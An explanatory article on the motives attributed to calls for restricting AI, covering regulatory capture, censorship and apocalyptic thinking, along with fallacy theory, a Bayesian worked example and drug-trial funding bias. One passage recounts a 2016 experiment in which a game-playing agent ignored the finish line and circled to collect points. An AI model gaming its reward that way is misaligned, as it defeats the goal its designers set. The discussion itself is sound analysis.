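# Motives attributed to calls for restricting AI: regulatory capture, censorship and apocalyptic thinking

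## The explanations and who offers them

Calls to restrict artificial intelligence come from some of the people who build it, from researchers who study its dangers, and from campaigners and legislators who worry about jobs, children or elections. Opponents answer some of these calls with arguments about AI, but they answer many others by claiming that the people making them want something other than safety. This is motive attribution, which means explaining someone's position by what they want rather than by the reasons they give.

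Three explanations recur. The capture explanation is that established AI companies want rules that keep competitors out. The censorship explanation is that officials and activists want control over what AI systems say. The apocalyptic explanation is that fear of AI is a new version of an old belief that the world is about to end. A related charge, that the warnings are really advertising, often comes from people who want more regulation. Supporters of restriction, in turn, say their opponents are protecting profits or investments, dislike government on principle, or treat technological progress as a faith.

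Much of the dispute is about existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. But many proposed rules are unrelated to that risk.

### What "restricting AI" covers

The phrase takes in measures with little in common, and an explanation that suits one of them can be useless for another. Many proposals concern frontier models, the most capable models of their time, which laws usually define by the computing power that went into training them. Some concern open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The main kinds of measure are these:

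- Disclosure. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols for frontier models, and exempts companies with yearly revenue below $500 million. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported the bill, as its chief executive Dario Amodei explained in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025).
- Testing. Under a voluntary American scheme that began with an executive order in June 2026, developers give the government up to 30 days' access to their strongest models before release, according to an article on the website of the Economic Security Project.
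- Licensing, under which a company needs official permission before it may develop or sell a model. The June order disclaims any mandatory licence.
- Blocking or delaying a release. Two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, went dark for 18 days in 2026 in a standoff over export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 when the government asked it to.
- Pausing development. An open letter of March 2023, which Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak signed, asked for an immediate moratorium on more powerful systems, as Michael Serazio recalls in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026).
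- Content rules, which limit what a model may write or depict, for instance hate speech or false claims about an election.

The capture explanation works best for testing and licensing rules, because large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, and for limits on open-weight models, which compete with paid ones. It fits a pause less well, because a pause would stop the leading companies' own work, although it might also suit whichever company is ahead. The censorship explanation fits content rules but is much less relevant to a duty to publish safety protocols. The apocalyptic explanation fits pauses and bans, but people can want a company to publish its test results without expecting the end of the world.

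A charge of regulatory capture can only be checked against a specific rule, because rules differ in whom they cover. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to aim frontier regulation at large developers rather than at models or uses. Such a rule exempts most start-ups, whereas a testing requirement for every model above some level of capability could apply to a small firm or a university.

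### Andreessen's essay of June 2023

Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) gives all three explanations. Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, borrowed a scheme from economics. The economist Bruce Yandle had used the name "bootleggers and Baptists" for an alliance between those who want a rule on principle and those who profit from it. The name refers to American restrictions on alcohol, which pleased both devout Christians and sellers of illegal drink.

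In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI vendors, protected from start-ups and open-source competition. He also counted as bootleggers any apparent Baptists who receive a salary or grant for raising the alarm.

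Andreessen's main claim is that sincere reformers, even those who are right about the danger, end up as cover for people who are neither sincere nor right, and that those people win. His example is banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail". Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, but by his account the big banks co-opted it and are now much larger. His claim is compatible with every warning about AI being true, because it is a prediction about what legislation does. One example from banking is thin support for that prediction, since the banks may have grown for other reasons.

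Andreessen wrote that attacking motives is not enough, and he offered two arguments against the extinction risk itself. He argued that AI is mathematics and code, so it has no wants and cannot decide to kill anyone, and that the people who fear extinction name no testable hypothesis and no observation that would prove them wrong. He then returned to motives, which he said he would not normally do. He suggested that some builders of AI dramatise its dangers to claim credit for the importance of their work. He also wrote that safety researchers "are paid to be doomers" and that belief in AI risk has become a cult.

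Andreessen used the word "cult" in a specific sense, that of millenarianism, the expectation of a coming transformation that will bring a perfected world. He copied out an encyclopedia's definition of it and inserted AI into each clause. The arrival of AI became the transformation, bans and airstrikes on data centres became the dramatic events that change the world, and the believers' reward became the satisfaction of having been right all along. He matched the definition's "new, purified world" with "AI bans", a poor fit because bans would leave roughly the present world with less AI in it.

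Alan Jacobs, who wrote marginal notes on Andreessen's essay, sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, but he complained that calling people cultists does not answer whether it will. Jacobs overstated this a little, since Andreessen does make two arguments on the merits, though they take up far less room than his discussion of motives. Jacobs also noticed that Andreessen promises infinitely compassionate AI tutors but insists that AI is only code when the subject is danger.

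In the same essay, Andreessen made the censorship charge in its usual form. He warned that rules against hate speech and misinformation in AI output would keep expanding, as he believes they did on social media, until a "thought police" of officials, companies and academics decided what AI may generate.

Andreessen expanded on the Prohibition comparison in a podcast interview that Fortune (2023) reported in July. By 2025, a version of the accusation of regulatory capture had reached the White House.

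### Sacks and Clark, October 2025

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that they are real creatures. He said he was optimistic about how far the technology will go and also "deeply afraid". One reason for his fear was a 2016 experiment in which an AI agent in a boat-racing game ignored the finishing line and drove in circles, repeatedly setting itself on fire, because that earned more points. Another was that AI systems had begun to write parts of the software for their successors.

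Clark mostly asked for disclosure, and he framed this as a demand on companies like his own. He said people who worry about jobs should "force us to share economic data" and people who worry about misaligned systems should force the companies to publish details about misalignment. He also attributed motives, saying that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is just a tool.

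David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, replied on the social network X the next day. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Lee (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that the post quoted Clark's essay.

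Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Sacks meant entry-barrier capture, in which established firms obtain strict rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. Clark's talk is weak evidence of such a strategy. Clark did not ask for a licensing regime or a limit on open-weight models, and a duty to publish data about one's own products would be an odd way to hold back start-ups. Anthropic's positions on actual bills are a better test.

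Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman publicly sided with Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) described in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

Amodei gave the company's full reply in his statement of 21 October. He wrote that Anthropic had long preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, and had backed SB 53 because Congress was slow. It had opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws because the moratorium offered no federal alternative, and the Senate had struck that provision by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic had supported the $500 million exemption in SB 53 and had proposed an early version of it. Start-ups, he added, were among its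 most important customers, so harming them "makes no sense for us".

The exemption bears directly on the charge, because a firm below the threshold carries none of the burden. The remark about customers is much less relevant, because a company can value its customers and still want fewer competitors. Tens of thousands of start-ups buy access to Claude, but an incumbent would have reason to fear only the few that train their own models.

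The two sides repeated the exchange in August 2026, after Sacks had left the adviser's post. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reported that it began when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Sacks repeated the capture charge. Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies, itself included, and favour smaller ones. He also wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks. In the argument that followed, Sacks compared a possible AI agency to the DMV, the American office for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval.

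### The capture charge from left and right

Anthropic had faced the charge before Sacks made it. Months earlier, Amodei had argued in *The New York Times* against the moratorium on state laws. The libertarian magazine *Reason* responded with *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, on the principle that anyone should be sceptical when the head of an incumbent firm calls for regulation.

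By 2026 the charge had become common across the political spectrum. On the right, Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, wrote in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only wealthy companies could afford the independent testing Amodei wants. He compared the proposal to a drug company designing the approval process for generic medicines and making it too expensive for any generic to pass. The conservative columnist Erick Erickson, in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), pointed to the old Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new trunk airline. Nick Gillespie, in Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026), recalled that Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, admitted in 2018 that a larger company "inherently just has the resources" to follow more rules and that a small one might struggle. Zuckerberg's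 remark supports the claim that rules can favour big firms, but it doesn't show why any given firm asks for them.

On the left, Kate Aronoff wrote in The New Republic in June 2026 that Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, want a regulatory regime that "preserves their business model". She compared them to oil companies, which endorsed climate agreements but kept lobbying against the laws that would have bound them. She acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, since the AI executives have been among the loudest in warning about the dangers of their own products, and that Amodei may well believe what he says. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), published in the same magazine, Timothy Noah called President Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

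Left and right came closest to agreeing in the autumn of 2026, over AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption for talks about safety. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Erickson, in a column that also ran in The Patriot Post as *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), told the companies to stop pretending they needed the exemption "so you can form a cartel".

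These writers agree less than they seem to, because many of them fear opposite failures. Miller fears rules that are too strict for small firms, while Aronoff, who wants stringent regulation, fears rules too weak to bind large ones. Aronoff's fear is of corrosive capture, in which firms obtain weak rules or none. The same fear appears earlier in AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*, where the institute's Sarah Myers West noted that OpenAI had asked for regulation of future models above some threshold, which left out everything it was already selling. Amodei offers such a threshold as protection for start-ups, but a critic on the left can see it as a way to exempt today's products.

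### Warnings as advertising

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, backed him and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent.

Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), described both statements as "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". On this view, a machine that could end humanity must be very powerful, and so worth an enormous investment. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, likewise thinks a warning can be both alarm and advertisement, "intentional or not". Jones (2026),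 in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, made a harsher version of the complaint for Pull the Plug, a British campaign against AI's harms. Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, has accused the company of fear-based marketing for its Mythos model, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*.

Once the charge covers unintended advertising, it becomes a claim about effects rather than motive, namely that frightening statements attract customers or capital. Some people in the business believe the reverse. According to Kahn, the investor Baker complained in August 2026 that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centres. Neither side offered measurements, but both could be partly right if the warnings impress investors and put off everyone else.

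A widely shared thread also offered a political explanation of Coxon's motives, casting him as a Democratic operative. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Marcus (2026) objected that it did so "without real evidence". Marcus considers the extinction scenario absurd, so defending Coxon did nothing to help his own argument.

### Motives attributed to opponents of regulation

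Profit is the motive that critics of the industry mention most, and for investors it comes from their stakes in AI companies. Andreessen's firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to a count that TIME repeated when it described him as selling a future in which he had a large stake. Discussing the June 2023 essay, the newsletter Disconnect said that Andreessen Horowitz had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency and that AI filled the gap when that market collapsed. Andreessen argued that people paid to attack AI are probably bootleggers, and the same reasoning applies to people whose fund gains from promoting it.

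A second motive is libertarian conviction. Replying to Baker in August 2026, Amodei wrote that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see any regulation as slowing technology and ending in capture, while people outside that "bubble" see it as a check on corporate power. He thought both views too simple. Attributing Baker's view to libertarianism is gentler than accusing him of greed, but it likewise explains why he holds the view without showing that it is wrong.

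Critics also describe the opposition as a faith in progress, and much of their evidence comes from Andreessen. In his June essay, he calls the spread of AI "a moral obligation". His October 2023 manifesto includes a list of enemy ideas, and Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quoted the passage that gives "existential risk" and "sustainability" as names for a six-decade "demoralization campaign". In Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?*, Robert Wright also questioned the judgment and intellectual honesty of the people who want AI to go faster.

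Some opponents of drastic measures do not base their case on either side's motives. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool, that people can and should remain in control of it, and that this does not require "drastic policy interventions".

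## What a motive can show about a claim

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on whether people can keep control of AI, and learning who pays the two of them would not help anyone decide that. Most of the accusations in this dispute ask the listener to reason differently, from what a person wants to whether that person is right. The inference involves three questions, and people often answer one of them and carry on as if they had answered them all:

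1. Does the person have the motive?
2. Did the motive cause the position?
3. Does that bear on whether the position is right?

Sacks charges that Anthropic uses fear to capture regulators. To establish that motive, he would have to show that the company would gain from the rules it supports and that its leaders care about the gain. An outsider can often estimate the gain, but it is much harder to know how much anyone cares about it.

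The second question is whether Anthropic would take the same position if it had nothing to gain. If its leaders feared AI before they had a company to protect, the company's interests did not cause the fear, though they might still affect which rules the leaders prefer and how hard they push for them. People can also have both a good reason and a selfish one, either of which would have been enough on its own.

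A claim can be true even if someone makes it only out of self-interest. A seller of smoke alarms, for example, may warn people about house fires only to make a sale, but the danger is still real.

### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief true or false only by how it arose. The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term in 1934. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) gives the example of arguing against smoking bans because the Nazis introduced one. The argument fails because overwhelming evidence shows that smoking is harmful, and doctors would have found that evidence even if the Nazi party had never existed.

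In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan discusses Xenophanes, a Greek thinker from before Socrates, who observed that the Greeks gave their gods human bodies and that horses would paint gods like horses if they had hands. This makes Greek theology look bad, but as Srinivasan points out, it is consistent with gods who really do look human.

She also recalls that Hans Reichenbach, who lost his post in Berlin in 1933 and fled to Istanbul, insisted that where a theory came from and whether it is justified are separate questions. He seems to have wanted an answer to the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own.

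C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, invented the word "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he became so silly. In the passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis compares a disputed belief to a sum, which can be checked only by working through it, not by speculating about the wishes of whoever did it. He had no objection to a psychological explanation once someone had found the mistake. A reader's comment under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes his complaint that Bulverists credit themselves with reasons and their opponents only with causes.

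Lewis's rule would entitle Gary Marcus, who has argued that the extinction scenario is absurd, to ask next why Jacob Coxon believes it. The people who called Coxon a Democratic operative did so without first arguing that he was wrong.

The rule is less helpful when nobody can do the calculation. There is no agreed calculation of the chance that AI causes human extinction, and most voters and legislators could not check one if it existed. They have to rely partly on other people's opinions, so it matters how those people formed them. The essay *The Genetic Fallacy* illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue. A person who can't search millions of positions can still trust its moves because of what they know about the program that produces them.

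A belief's origin is sometimes evidence that it is true. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Kevin Klement describes an argument that a belief is true because its truth best explains why people hold it. Anyone who says that AI must be dangerous because the people building it are frightened is making this argument. Klement adds that reasoning about a belief's origin can also refute such an argument. If something else, such as commercial advantage or a shared subculture, better explains the builders' fear, then the fear gives little reason to believe in the danger. So it is fair to bring up motives against an appeal to how many insiders are worried, but not against an experiment that those insiders had published in full.

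### When it is fair to attack the speaker

In a circumstantial ad hominem, someone argues against a claim by pointing to the interests or situation of the person making it. David Hitchcock notes in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* that logic textbooks usually list it as a fallacy, but he disagrees with them.

Douglas Walton, a philosopher at the University of Winnipeg who wrote widely on the subject, took a middle position. According to Scientific American, he thought attacks on a person are usually fallacious but can be legitimate when the person's character bears on the point at issue. *Formalization of the Ad Hominem Argumentation Scheme* treats the circumstantial version as a defeasible argument, whose conclusion stands unless further information overturns it. Each such pattern of argument comes with critical questions for testing a particular case. For an accusation of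 profit-seeking, the obvious questions are whether the speaker stands to gain and whether the claim depends on the speaker's word.

The second of these probably matters more. In *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, Hitchcock distinguishes doubting a statement supported only by the speaker's credibility from replying to an argument, whose premises anyone can examine. He also discusses the cases that the logicians Ralph Johnson and Tony Blair accept as clearly legitimate, including attacks on a supposed expert and on a candidate for office.

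Amodei has made claims of both kinds. When he says that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, he is describing the company's reasoning, so a listener can reasonably ask what else the company might want. His interests are irrelevant to his claim that SB 53 exempts smaller companies, because anyone can check it by reading the law.

Some critics go further and try to exclude the speaker from the discussion. *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton 1993) examines the move of telling an opponent that someone in their situation has no business taking a particular view. A familiar version in this dispute is that a company racing to build frontier models is in no position to warn about them. That may be a good criticism of the company, but it doesn't change how dangerous the models are.

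### Debunking arguments

Philosophers have a more careful version of "you only believe that because", called a debunking argument. According to *Debunking arguments* (2019), these arguments typically start from a premise about what does or doesn't explain a belief and end with a negative conclusion about the belief's standing. The conclusion is usually that the belief is unjustified, which is a weaker claim than that it is false.

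Explaining what caused a belief does not always undermine it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with his belief that a friend's new baby is a boy, which comes from his memory that the child is called Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. An explanation undermines a belief when the cause has no connection with the truth, which Srinivasan calls "alethic indifference". The test is roughly whether the belief would have arisen regardless of whether it was true.

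The apocalyptic explanation of AI fears is an argument of this type. If the fear is only an old expectation attached to a new technology, people would feel it even if AI were harmless. The same argument applies to faith in progress, which would produce confidence in AI even if AI were dangerous.

Srinivasan doubts that such arguments work in general, and she counts White among the other doubters. Part of her reason is that the critic has to describe how the belief was formed, and the description tends to assume the answer. In her example, a critic says that her feminism is merely what her education taught her, and she replies that she bases it on reflection about women's experiences. To decide which description is correct, one has to judge whether that reflection is any good, which was the original disagreement.

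If a critic says that an AI researcher picked up their fears from the people they associate with, the researcher could reply that the fears come from experiments. The critic would then have to look at the experiments.

She also thinks the argument can be self-defeating. If a belief is unjustified because its holder would have believed otherwise with a different upbringing, then belief in the philosophical principle behind the argument is unjustified for the same reason. This objection is more damaging to arguments about all of morality or religion than to a claim about one company's lobbying, where documents and dates might establish cause and effect.

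Egeland (2022), in *The epistemology of debunking argumentation*, argues that debunking arguments generally have a simple and valid form, and that whether one succeeds depends on the particular causal story. Anyone who makes such an argument about AI therefore has to produce evidence for the story. Plausibility isn't enough, because plausible stories can be told about everyone.

### A worked example

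Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a motive should reduce the weight given to a warning. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that some danger from AI is real. A speaker with nothing to gain would warn about it with probability 0.9 if it is real and 0.1 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. The rule is easiest to apply with odds:

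odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 2.25, or a probability of about 69%. In 1,000 such cases, the danger is real in 200, and the speaker warns in 180 of those. The speaker also warns in 80 of the other 800, so 180 of the 260 warnings are correct.

Now suppose the speaker profits from warning and would warn with probability 0.6 even if the danger were not real. There are still 180 correct warnings, but now 480 false ones. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the listener's belief rises only to about 27%.

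| Speaker | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 69% |
| Profits from warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Would warn regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 20% |
| Loses by warning | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 86% |

The motive makes the warning much weaker evidence, but the warning still leaves the listener slightly more worried. If the speaker would warn regardless, the listener's estimate of the danger stays at 20%. The warning would count against the danger only if the speaker were more likely to give it when the danger isn't real. That could happen if a company with a dangerous product kept quiet for fear of the law, while one with a harmless product gave warnings to make it seem powerful. But a critic who believes AI companies behave this way has to show more than that the companies profit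 from warnings.

The last row covers people who lose something by speaking up. A warning from a researcher who gives up a job and shares to make it is better evidence than one from a chief executive whose company might gain. The difference shrinks if the researcher's next career rewards the warning.

The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. Suppose a speaker with no stake has a 90% chance of saying that all is well if the danger is unreal, and a 10% chance if it is real. Hearing this should lower a listener's belief in the danger from 20% to about 3%. An investor in AI might be just as likely to say it if the danger is unreal, but have a 60% chance of saying it even if the danger is real. The listener's belief should then fall only to about 14%.

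All these figures are invented, and people who disagree about AI would fill in the table differently. The speakers may also not be independent. Four independent warnings with a ratio of 1.5 each would together raise the belief from 20% to about 56%, but if the speakers are colleagues repeating one another, the last three warnings add little to the first.

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers*, describes the same kind of adjustment in words: people who attribute a bias to someone discount that person's testimony. The discount applies only to the testimony. If the speaker also provides a test that the listener can run, the result has its own likelihood ratio, which doesn't depend on the speaker's motive. A result four times as likely if the danger is real would raise the listener's probability that it is real from 27% to 60%. Clark's boat-racing experiment is this kind of evidence,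 because other researchers can rerun it whatever they think of Clark.

### What happens when money is at stake in medicine

Nobody has measured, for AI warnings, the value given as "0.6" in this example. Medicine is different because thousands of drug trials have reported both their results and their funders.

Lundh and colleagues compared manufacturer-funded studies with other studies in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review for Cochrane, the international network that assesses medical evidence. They included 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Manufacturer-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to have favourable results on whether the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable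 overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the evidence for the first figure as moderate in quality and for the second as low. They had only four papers on harms and could not tell whether there was a difference.

The manufacturers' studies did no worse than other studies on the usual checks of method, and slightly better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their results less often than in other studies (risk ratio 0.83). The reviewers inferred a bias that the standard checks do not detect.

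*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared psychiatric trials of the same pairs of drugs under different funders, and found that a drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid. Comparing the same pairs addresses the possible objection that companies pay for trials of the drugs most likely to work. In one pair, described by ScienceBlog, Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

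Differences in dosage, trial length and patients did not explain the gap. Publication bias, the tendency for unwelcome results to go unpublished, explained an important part of it, and Oostrom suggests that registering trials in advance may help.

This complicates the idea that a motive can't affect evidence anyone can check. Each published Effexor trial may have been sound, but readers saw only a selection of the trials. A company that publishes alarming or reassuring tests of its models might be selecting too, and someone who can rerun every published test still doesn't know about the unpublished ones.

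The direction of the bias is also less predictable than it seems. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that animal experiments on cholesterol drugs showed larger benefits when industry had not funded them. One possible reason is that a company wants accurate results when deciding whether to pay for expensive human trials. Even so, 18 of the 19 industry-funded studies reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others. In hand surgery, *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* reports positive main results in 46.9% of industry-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

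A very large financial motive therefore made favourable drug results about a quarter more common. That is a serious problem for patients, but company trials are still far from worthless, and the medical profession has not ignored them. Under *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, researchers should name the funders and describe their exact role in the design, conduct and analysis.

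Drug trials are only loosely comparable to forecasts about AI. Trials follow strict protocols, which leave less room for wishful thinking, so a motive could easily influence forecasts more than it influences trials.

### The symmetry rule

Drug researchers could measure the effect of money because they applied the same test to every trial, including those with funders they trusted. People arguing about AI rarely apply the same test to every side. They tend to attribute their opponents' views to money or temperament and their own to the evidence.

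The sociologist David Bloor proposed a rule against this in 1976, as part of what he called the strong programme in the sociology of knowledge. The teaching notes for *SOCI 325*, a university course, list the programme's four requirements: explanations of belief should be causal, cover true beliefs as well as false ones, use the same types of cause for both, and apply to sociology itself. The third requirement, the symmetry rule, doesn't imply that all beliefs are equally good. Freedman (2005) calls the strong programme "exclusively descriptive" because it is meant only to explain why people hold the beliefs they do.

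For AI, the rule means that anyone who looks for a financial motive behind Amodei's warnings should also look for one behind Andreessen's optimism. If a subculture can explain fear of AI, a subculture might also explain enthusiasm for it. The rule also covers campaign groups and academics, who have their own funders and reputations. Applying it to everyone could well still show that one side has far more money at stake.

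The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander is more pessimistic about arguments from bias. In *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), he argues that one can think of a bias for any position. People might support a moon colony because of science fiction, or oppose it because they dislike technology. He adds that people notice the biases against their own side and think the ones in its favour are irrelevant. Telling people that they may be biased usually gives them nothing to act on, because they already knew that and their opinion still seems right to them.

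Alexander also points out that the people most affected by an issue are often the best informed. A teacher has more at stake than a plumber in a debate about teachers' pay, and probably knows more about teaching. In AI, the people who know frontier models best mostly work for the companies that sell them, so ignoring everyone with a stake would mean ignoring most of these experts. Alexander finds no clear principle for when to trust the affected party more or less, and he suspects that people choose whichever suits their side.

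He does allow that pointing out a bias is reasonable when the bias is surprising, when someone has measured it, or when a less biased source is available. Everyone already knows that AI executives own shares in AI companies, but a think tank's undisclosed funding from one of those companies would be news. Advice not to trust the company's safety tests is much more useful if an outside laboratory can run them.

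### Testimony nobody can check, and power over rules

Motives deserve a lot of weight in two situations. The first is testimony that nobody else can check. If a company describes how an unreleased model behaved in a private test, outsiders can't repeat the test, so they have to consider what the company would have said if the result had been different. This applies to both alarming and reassuring reports. The second is promises, since a voluntary commitment is a statement about future conduct, and what a company wants is a fair guide to what it will do. How audiences react when they hear about a conflict of interest is a separate question that takes experiments to settle.

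Motives also matter in choosing who drafts or enforces a rule. A finished bill has the same effects whoever asked for it, and critics can work out from its text which firms it covers and what it would cost them. But legislation usually leaves someone to set the threshold of computing power, raise it as chips improve, decide which tests count and grant exemptions. Outsiders can't check those decisions in advance, so it makes sense to ask what the people making them want. An official who hopes to work for a large AI company is a risk in such a post, as is one who wants AI development to stop and could stop it by refusing every approval.

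The AI companies' motives for requesting an antitrust exemption don't affect whether AI is dangerous, but they matter a great deal in deciding whether to grant the exemption. It would let competitors talk in private about how fast to release their products, and they could use those talks to prevent accidents or to protect their prices.

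## How strict rules can help established firms

Long before anyone proposed regulating AI, economists were studying how companies use government to protect their prices. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Most later work on regulatory capture builds on this article, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in a retrospective that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it.

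Stigler asked why an industry would seek rules instead of money. American oil companies had obtained quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. By his figures, $2.5 billion in cash should have been equally attractive to the industry. But refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer it attracted. This led him to hypothesize that any industry with enough political power will try to control who may enter it. He also expected industries to seek limits on substitutes for their products.

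Stigler tested the theory on trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited their weight, and trucks were taking freight from the railways. He predicted looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where the average rail journey was long, because trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances. The data fitted his predictions, and the three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. The closest parallel in AI would be a seller of paid models that wanted limits on open-weight ones.

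Stigler also found that politics favours small firms within an industry. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%. A scheme that serves an industry can therefore favour its smaller firms, so an exemption for small companies in an AI law doesn't prove that large companies didn't influence it.

Stigler's "as a rule" was probably too strong. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket, an online magazine published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists five core weaknesses in his article, and the first is that he overclaims.

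### Why regulators go along

In 1976 Bruce Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. Many of them already knew it, and some of the companies he spoke to feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. Drawing on this experience, he concluded in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that regulators try to minimise their own difficulties, such as mistakes, enforcement work and conflict with legislators. A simple rule that treats everyone alike reduces all of these, even if it is an expensive way to reach the goal. In his example of laws that closed bars on Sundays, officials were content because the laws were easy to administer.

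Applied to AI, Yandle's theory predicts uniform rules that cost more than is needed to achieve the same level of safety. It doesn't require anyone to be insincere, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that applies the theory to AI, accepts that many safety advocates mean what they say. Its evidence that AI companies are seeking capture is mainly that they would gain from it. Competition is intense, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023, so an established company might well want relief from competition. Writing for Econlib, Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro inferred the same motive from Sam Altman's proposal to the Senate for an agency that would license large models. In both cases, the evidence shows that companies would benefit from capture, but not whether any of them sought it.

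### When raising rivals' costs pays

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains when a company gains by making its competitors' business more expensive. It contrasts this with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive a competitor out and hopes to recover the money later. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rival stays in the market, because a rival with higher costs produces less and the market price goes up. One example in the paper is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out competitors at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

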